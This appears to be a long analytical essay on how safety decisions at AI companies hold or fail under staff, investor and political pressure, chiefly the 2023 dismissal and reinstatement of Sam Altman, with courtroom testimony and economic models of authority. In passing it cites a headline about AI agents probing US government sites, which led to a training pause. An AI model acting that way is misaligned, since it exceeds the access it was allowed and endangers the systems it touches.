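# Making high-stakes AI safety decisions hold under social and financial pressure

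## What does it mean for a safety decision to stick?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each of these companies has a governing body, a small group with formal power over the company. This may be a board of directors, a committee of that board, or a trust that chooses directors. If its members judge the danger too great, a governing body can sometimes dismiss the chief executive, stop the release of a model or halt the training of the next one.

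Decisions of this kind impose losses, and the people who bear them tend to resist. Staff threaten to leave, investors to withhold money, and officials to retaliate. A backlash is organised resistance by staff, investors, customers, partners, government or the public. Some safety decisions last only days under a backlash, while others last for months.

A safety decision *sticks* if pressure alone does not undo it and it stays in force until it has served its purpose or relevant new evidence justifies a change. It need not be permanent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Staff used the time to harden the computer systems in which models train and to extend the monitoring of those models. If they finished that work, the pause stuck,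 even though it was short. Likewise, if a board holds back a model because of an alarming test result and then learns that the test was faulty, it should release the model, and the reversal would not mean that the decision had failed to stick.

The definition is hard to apply when the purpose is vague. When OpenAI paused training again in September 2026, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Outsiders cannot observe confidence, so they cannot easily tell whether a pause ended because the safeguards were ready or because the company lost patience. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) a few weeks earlier, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

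### Sticking and being right

Whether a safety decision sticks is a separate question from whether it is right. One board might hold back a harmless model for a year because nobody cares enough to contest the decision, while another might correctly identify a dangerous model but be forced by its own staff to back down within days.

Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, similarly separate whether a decision was good from whether it stands. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a board that decided with due care and in good faith, so long as most of its directors had no conflict of interest. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, explains that the rule applies even if the decision later proves unwise.

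It is also much harder to establish that a decision was right than that it held. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. The length of that delay is easier to determine than whether it was necessary, because nobody saw what an earlier release would have done.

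Durability also has a drawback, because whatever protects a sound decision also protects a mistaken one. Anthropic faced this problem when it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company and the power to elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic wanted an arrangement that was hard to undo, but acknowledged that people rarely get such arrangements right on the first try.

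### Four kinds of decision

AI companies have recently made decisions of four kinds that matter here:

- Removing an executive: OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recounts.
- Halting a release: on 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported.
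- Pausing training: in November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
- Refusing a customer: in February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as it explained in Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

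The Altman case belongs on the list even though an independent review attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. A board removing an executive for safety reasons would use the same power and could expect much the same resistance.

The four kinds of decision can fail in different ways. A dismissal fails if the person returns, and a halted release ends with a single launch. A training pause loses a company more ground every week that competitors keep working. Customers can challenge a refusal whenever a contract comes up for negotiation. Who made the decision also matters. In the examples above, company management announced the halt, the delay and the refusal as its own policy, whereas the dismissal set a board against the chief executive and much of the staff.

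### What a board does, and for whom

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* chapter, the board of directors, not the shareholders, manages a company or directs those who do. In practice the board chooses and supervises the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Directors act by majority vote of those present at a meeting, and a majority of all directors must attend unless the company's own rules differ. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can commit the company.

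Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of a person who manages other people's affairs to act in their interest. It has two parts, loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders, never for personal gain. Care means informing oneself properly before deciding, though courts generally step in only for gross negligence.

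In an ordinary company, this duty requires directors to try to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and lets them consider other people only as a means to that end, according to the summary of case law in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). A director can still stop a profitable but dangerous product, but would have to argue that a disaster would cost the shareholders more than stopping it.

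OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic both use a different legal form, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

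A Delaware court explained the difference in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, citing an older rule that directors selling control of a company must seek the highest price. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue price alone. Greco and Guarnera stress that the law protected the directors. It treats them as having met their duty to shareholders if they were informed and disinterested and their decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

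That case concerned a financing, but the statutory protection covers any decision that involves the three-way balance, so shareholders who sued over a halted release would probably find it hard to win. The statute equally protects directors who weigh the risks and release the model anyway. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to benefit, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or $2 million worth, if that is less, in a listed company) can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic likewise concluded that its own legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

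Changing who appoints directors can change whom they answer to. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give a particular class of shares the right to elect directors, so control need not depend on the size of an investment. A nonprofit, which has no shareholders of its own, can therefore control a company in which it owns a minority stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company's equity after the October 2025 restructuring, compared with Microsoft's roughly 27%, but it appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes a comparison with the Danish foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, a structure more common in Europe.

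A nonprofit that controls a company still has a financial motive if its wealth consists of the company's shares, because it loses money when they fall in value. OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Delaware's attorney general addressed part of this problem by requiring, as a condition of the restructuring, that the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security issues, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports.

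### Three ways a decision fails

The most visible way a safety decision can fail to stick is formal reversal, where the governing body votes to undo it. By default this takes only an ordinary majority, as the original decision did, so one or two directors changing their minds may be enough.

A decision can also fail because the people who made it are replaced. In most Delaware companies, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors without giving a reason, although if one class of shares elects a director, only that class can do so. Directors may also resign under pressure, without a vote. OpenAI reversed its 2023 dismissal of Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Replacement does damage even when the original decision formally stands, because the new directors know that their predecessors lost their seats after making it.

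Quiet dilution leaves the decision officially in force but removes its practical effect. A company that has paused training could reclassify a training run as an evaluation. It could hold a model back from the public but supply it to a growing list of selected partners, or accept weaker safeguards than it first planned. Outsiders may never notice, because there is no vote to report and nobody resigns. The reporting rules for public benefit corporations help only a little. The law requires a statement on the public benefit just once every two years, addressed to shareholders, and the company need not publish it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Outside groups try to provide the missing scrutiny. Not For Private Gain (2026) examined whether OpenAI was keeping to the terms of its restructuring and set out what the company's first progress report should contain.

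A company can soften its tone without diluting its decision. In March 2026 Anthropic apologised for a leaked internal post about its dispute with the Department of War, but in the same statement it restated its objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

### Pressure and evidence

Social pressure comes from other people's opinions and loyalties, as when OpenAI's employees revolted against Altman's dismissal. It can also reinforce a decision. More than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, according to PC Gamer.

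Financial pressure involves both money and market position. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI acknowledged that tighter security in its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

Political pressure comes from people who hold state power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to Anthropic's refusal by directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic said was historically reserved for US adversaries. But politicians do not all push in the same direction. In September 2026, lawmakers were urging AI companies to slow down while President Trump, as Condon reported, insisted that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

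Unlike pressure, evidence gives directors a reason to think that a decision was mistaken or has served its purpose, and that reason is equally good whoever supplies it. Evidence can also prompt a safety decision. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early signs that a forthcoming model might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

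A single protest can combine pressure with a valid argument. Suppose a hundred engineers sign a letter saying that the board has misread the safety tests and that they will resign unless it releases the model. The decision has not stuck if the directors release the model because of the threat, but the definition allows them to release it if they check the tests and find that the engineers are right. It can help directors to imagine the same argument coming from someone with nothing to threaten, and to consider whether it would still persuade them.

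Even judges disagree about how to draw this line. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The majority thought the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. A month earlier, in a related case, Judge Rita Lin had found that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Directors who have only days or hours to decide during a backlash are unlikely to find the distinction easier to draw.

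### Four questions for any case

A reader can compare safety decisions by asking who opposed each one, what people gave up for it, how long it held, and what ended it.

Anthropic's refusal is a fairly clear example of a safety decision holding under pressure. The Department of War opposed it, with the president's backing. The refusal put a large contract at risk and led to a blacklisting, which the company was still fighting on 13 October 2026, when it petitioned against the appeals court's ruling (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). By then the refusal had held for more than seven months.

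It is harder to judge whether the delay in training Anthropic's next model has stuck. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet investors showed no sign of objecting. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them. When a decision meets little resistance, it is hard to know how it would fare against a real backlash. The delay is also still in progress. It runs until January 2027 at the earliest, and Amodei has promised to extend it if safety progress falls short. The delay will have stuck if training starts because the security and alignment work is done, but not if it starts because a competitor has pulled ahead.

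## Why was Sam Altman's dismissal reversed within five days?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

For about two years, the public knew about these events mainly from leaks and interviews. Better evidence came from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and his lawyers used the dismissal to attack Altman's honesty. On 1 October 2025, they questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the four directors, under oath. Sutskever and Altman testified in person at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The jury watched recorded testimony from two more of the four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley,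 and from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer.

The trial did not settle whose account is right. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk vowed to appeal (PBS). Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, and only indirectly whether Altman had misled his board.

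The witnesses also had personal interests. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever put his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Murati had founded a rival company. Altman was defending his job, and told the jury that he did not accept the testimony depicting him as dishonest. Their testimony still deserves more weight than anonymous press accounts where the two conflict, because they spoke under oath and under their own names, and some of what they said embarrassed them.

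### The memo

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were founders of OpenAI. The other three were independent: Toner, who worked at a policy research centre at Georgetown University; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

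Those departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A majority of the six-member board was four, so he needed all three independent directors to vote with him.

They wanted evidence. Sutskever recalled that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

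Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did much of the story around them. For instance, the memo stated that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer whose views, according to the memo, Altman had misreported. The memo suggested other people the directors might interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had contacted them and did not recall discussing it with the rest of the board. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had fully believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

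Secondhand evidence can still be true. At the trial, Murati stood by her central complaint that Altman kept "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She had also criticised his management in a document she apparently shared with him in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal (Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026). The independent directors had their own grievances, which Toner said the two executives' concerns had reinforced. But so much of the memo depended on Murati that the board would have little left to show anyone if she declined to back it in public.

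Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo only to the independent directors, by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The worry had some basis, since the group needed every vote. But such secrecy made it hard to interview witnesses, ask staff for their views or warn Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

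Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed a board that was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had thought about the dismissal for a year, but he had spent that year waiting for the votes, and the directors seem to have spent very little time planning for what would happen once they had them. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

### From Thursday to Wednesday

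On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, Field reports.

The directors told Altman in a video call around noon on Friday, minutes before the news became public. The board's announcement, OpenAI (2023), gave as its only reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors' work. It said they had reached this conclusion after "a deliberative review process" but gave no example. It said more about Murati's qualifications than about Altman's failings, and it anticipated "a seamless transition". The board also removed Brockman as chairman and said he would stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

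Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning of Altman's dismissal. He testified that the board should have contacted him first and that its handling of the matter was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

By Saturday the directors were facing a campaign to reverse the dismissal. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and saying "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). According to press reports from that day, investors were lobbying for Altman's return and the board was already discussing it.

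Sutskever testified that the directors also considered a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, its closest rival, whose leaders would have taken charge. He did not know which side had approached the other. On a call with the board, Anthropic's co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

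By Sutskever's account, the executives told the board at a meeting after the dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in substance, that it could be consistent with the mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area, benefits all of humanity. A company can logically serve that aim by ceasing to exist. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that this was definitely not one of them. For employees, it must have been alarming to hear this from a director who had not yet told them what Altman had done.

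On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board said in a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision" and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. In a text to Nadella, apparently about this statement, Murati said she would not put her name to it. By then she had rehired Altman, according to the messages Field describes, and hoped Nadella could "help undo this". That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. When Altman asked Murati how things were going, she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

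By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, and it was willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff too. More than 700 of the company's about 770 employees, with Murati listed first, signed a letter to the board threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that day in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer about his signature as a sign that they were "close to having the board resign". Even Shear, the board's new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

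OpenAI dates the decision to rehire Altman to Tuesday 21 November; other accounts put his reinstatement on the 22nd. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, an economist. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

### What the investigation found

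The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024 but no full report.

WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. It had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Taylor added that the directors had acted in good faith, the Daily Journal reported.

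The review's criticisms of process closely match what Sutskever said under oath a year and a half later. That agreement makes them more credible, which matters because the board that commissioned the review owed its existence to the reversal and had an obvious interest in the findings. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

WilmerHale began its review on 8 December 2023, more than two weeks after Altman's return, so its findings cannot have been the reason for reinstating him. By the definition used here, the dismissal did not stick, because the directors reversed it before anyone had investigated the evidence.

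### Was it a safety decision?

WilmerHale found that the decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Two executives had told employees much the same that weekend. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Lightcap ruled out safety as a cause on Saturday and blamed "a breakdown in communication", and Shear denied on Sunday that the board had acted on any specific disagreement about safety. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". The blogger thezvi, who is sympathetic to the directors, goes further in *OpenAI #12* and calls the safety explanation a false narrative that Altman's allies spread to discredit them.

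The directors described concerns about Altman's conduct that bore on safety, rather than a dispute over a dangerous model. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and spoke of a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. She also mentioned his manipulation of board processes, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Reuters reports that Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct stood in the way of any ambitious goal, including safe AGI.

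Some of the disputed incidents did concern safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the deployment safety board, that reviewed models and features before release. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Both claims come from reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises.

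Murati testified under oath about a third incident. She said Altman told her the legal department had said a new model did not need to go before the safety board, and that this was untrue. The press report *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memo also included the allegation, but his testimony does little to corroborate it because he had heard it from Murati and had not asked Kwon. He admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

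David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofits, had to assume that the disputed facts were true. If they were, he said, a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be harmless. This is the best argument for calling the dismissal a safety decision. OpenAI's directors had no laboratory of their own, so they could not have known when to stop a release if they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety reviews.

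WilmerHale's finding and the directors' account therefore conflict less than they seem to. The directors voted to remove Altman because they had lost confidence in him, and nearly all their information came through him, including facts about safety. No alarming test result or reckless launch prompted the vote. The directors may also have seen a larger danger. Murati told Altman in a message that they would not care if everyone quit, and that they just did not want his "hand on agi".

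OpenAI's directors based their decision on a long series of incidents. Each was arguable by itself, but together they persuaded the people who had lived through them. A decision made on that basis is unusually hard to defend in public because the board has no single piece of evidence to point to, as it would if it had blocked a release after the model failed a test.

### Why the directors explained so little

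WilmerHale concluded that the statement of 17 November was accurate. The statement's fault was that it contained too little. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Nadella testified that the phrase about candour raised more questions than it answered, and that he pressed board members for details but got no meaningful reply. Murati also pressed them for a fuller justification.

The former directors have explained their secrecy before the vote much better than their silence after it. They kept the plan secret because they feared that Altman would stop them. Toner came closest to explaining the silence in her testimony. She said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow". According to Toner, Murati did not seem to grasp that her own support would do much to make the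 decision legitimate, and seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board.

This suggests that the directors had counted on Murati to vouch for them. Speaking without her was also awkward, because publishing the screenshots could have exposed the interim chief executive as the main source against her predecessor, on the weekend when she was supposed to be holding the company together. That would explain why the directors stuck to one abstract sentence, but none of them has said that this was the reason, and they could have described incidents that Toner knew of independently, such as the safety approvals.

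Toner and McCauley gave more detail only when it could no longer affect the outcome. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the aim of the dismissal had been to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. After WilmerHale finished its investigation, she and McCauley said in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024).

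Toner did not give a list of specific examples until May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT's release, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two executives had also reported what they called psychological abuse, with documents to support it. The headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted her remark that the board had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Under oath, Toner said more exactly that she herself first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

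An ordinary employee could have understood any of these examples. It is uncertain whether they would have changed minds in November 2023, and Murati's conduct suggests they might not have. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, she wrote to Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She signed the letter even though she had heard the full case, much of which had originally come from her.

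### Which explanations fit the evidence

People have blamed the reversal on thin evidence, the board's silence, the lack of a prepared successor, employees' shares and Microsoft's offer. These causes affected one another, and we can't tell from a single case how much each contributed, but the order of events and the testimony narrow the range of plausible answers.

Sutskever's change of side is the easiest cause of the reversal to overrate. The board had four members once Altman and Brockman were off it, so when Sutskever defected, the other three still had a majority and could legally have carried on without him. With all four voting, he would have needed two of them to restore Altman. His signature on the employees' letter mattered because he was the company's most respected scientist and had helped to bring about Altman's dismissal.

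Ilya Sutskever has given a consistent reason for switching sides. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, as quoted by the Observer. He denied worrying about his shares. Reuters reports that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. The plan therefore probably didn't cause his first doubts, though he may have known of it by the time he signed the employees' letter.

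The employees had not seen the board's evidence, so its weakness cannot have swayed them directly. It hurt the board through the few people who asked for proof. Even Shear, who had just accepted the job from this board, wanted evidence before he would defend its decision. If the directors had completed an inquiry with more witnesses than Murati, they would have had evidence to show him. The inquiry might also have changed their own minds, since WilmerHale, which had far more material, did not think that Altman had to be removed.

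There is a stronger case that the dismissal failed because the board lacked a successor who supported it. The directors had named Murati interim chief executive without securing her support. Within three days she had rehired Altman, asked Microsoft's chief executive for help and put her name at the top of the letter against the board. She said at the trial that, despite her complaints about Altman, she had wanted him to stay because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The letter's signatories objected to how the directors had carried out the dismissal and to their replacing Murati after two days. It is hard to see how the decision could have survived an interim chief executive who was working to undo it, though one who defended it might not have saved it either.

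Nobody can tell from the letter how much money mattered. Employees had a strong financial reason to sign, because they were waiting for a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and the crisis had put it in doubt. The sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, went ahead after Altman's return. But employees were also loyal to Altman, feared for their projects and, according to Toner, feared retaliation if they did not support him. Since nearly everybody signed, there is no sizeable group of refusers to compare them with.

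The backlash began before Microsoft's offer, with the first resignations on the Friday. Altman wrote in one of his messages that the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If that is right, the directors were wavering before either the offer or the letter. But they then hired Shear and restated their decision, and they gave way only after both the offer and the letter had arrived. Because the letter's signatories threatened to take up the offer, it is impossible to separate the effects of the two.

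Nadella denied that Microsoft had pressured the board. He testified that he was trying to reassure customers and to keep Altman's team from leaving for Google, Musk's company or a new startup: "We wanted to hang on to the band." Altman's messages from the Sunday cast some doubt on this account, because they show that Nadella was at least negotiating on Altman's side. Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement for the board would not work, and that they needed to start preparing a "plan b".

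Whatever the intent behind it, Microsoft's offer changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. Until then, they could still have kept Altman away from OpenAI's technology if they were willing to lose most of the company. Afterwards, he stood to continue the same work with the same people at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority. If they acted to keep AGI out of Altman's hands, the reason Murati gave in her message, then by refusing to yield they would probably have lost the company without achieving that.

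## How can staff and investors defeat a board's legal authority?

OpenAI's directors still had the legal power to keep Altman out when they agreed to take him back. But nearly all of the company's staff had threatened to leave, and a board cannot develop AI without staff.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave economists terms for this gap. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their account, one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, mainly because of differences in information.

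Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the managers who report to it. They must choose among several projects whose merits neither knows at first. The board finds out the facts with probability E, and the managers with probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best. An uninformed board approves whatever informed managers recommend, because a project it chose blindly could be much worse. Leaving aside the cost of finding out the facts, the board can expect

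E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to the board of its favourite project and α is the fraction of that value it can expect from the managers' favourite. Suppose a busy board learns the facts 20% of the time and its managers 90% of the time. The board then makes its own choice in 20% of cases, while the managers' recommendation prevails in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), even though the board could legally overrule every one.

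Managers gain more real authority when the board has too much to oversee or must decide quickly. The Mendocino Voice reports that McCauley described a similar weakness at OpenAI. She testified that its nonprofit structure was supposed to resist investor pressure but depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

The directors had made up their own minds about Altman, so information alone cannot explain the reversal. The board lost control when staff threatened to quit. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves this out by assuming that the principal never chooses anything bad enough to make the agent leave, though they note that quitting comes in naturally once that assumption is dropped. They also quote the economist Herbert Simon's older idea that workers accept a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". Dismissing Altman without an explanation fell outside that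 area for most of OpenAI's employees.

### The price of holding out

If staff can leave, a board that refuses to back down is betting that they won't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's directors valued the company at 100 if it carried on without Altman, 40 if he returned to run it, and 10 if the staff left. If p is the probability that the staff would leave, holding out had an expected value of 100 × (1 − p) + 10 × p, which is more than 40 only if p is below two thirds.

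A rival's job offer makes people more likely to leave, which raises p. It can also make an empty company a worse outcome for the board, because the same people will continue the same work elsewhere. If the value of an empty company falls from 10 to −20, the directors should hold out only if p is below one half.

Toner described both effects in her testimony. She said Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella testified that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". Even if that was his aim, the offer strengthened Altman's position.

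In economics, an outside option is what a person can fall back on if a negotiation fails. OpenAI's staff had several. Salesforce was trying to recruit them (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*), but Microsoft could take the whole group and let it resume work quickly. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's supercomputers and held a licence to use and sell its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), so it mainly lacked the people. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary to employ them. It also reports that Microsoft estimated the cost at nearly $25 billion, whereas *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion.

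OpenAI's other investors had no alternative comparable to Microsoft's. Fortune (2023) pointed out that they would own part of an empty company if the staff moved to Microsoft. So they had a strong reason to want Altman back, and some had discussed suing. Microsoft could accept either outcome, which gave it influence over the settlement. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. But Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella acknowledged internal messages in which he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. Nadella therefore had a good deal of the real authority over the appointments.

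### Shares that employees have not yet sold

Unsold equity can give employees a financial reason to oppose a board. OpenAI salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity packages worth about $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider reporting. An employee share sale was due to close in early December 2023, and the buyers had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, so employees had a reason to want him back.

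The same shares made quitting expensive, which should have made the threat to quit less believable. Wccftech reports that Microsoft promised only verbally to match employees' pay, and that one employee doubted it would replace their lost equity. A former employee later described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

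If that is right, the directors may have overestimated how many people would leave. Testing the threat would still have been risky. An employee who would rather stay at OpenAI may leave anyway once enough colleagues have gone, because there would be little left to stay for.

### How one signature leads to another

The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed a theory of such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks.

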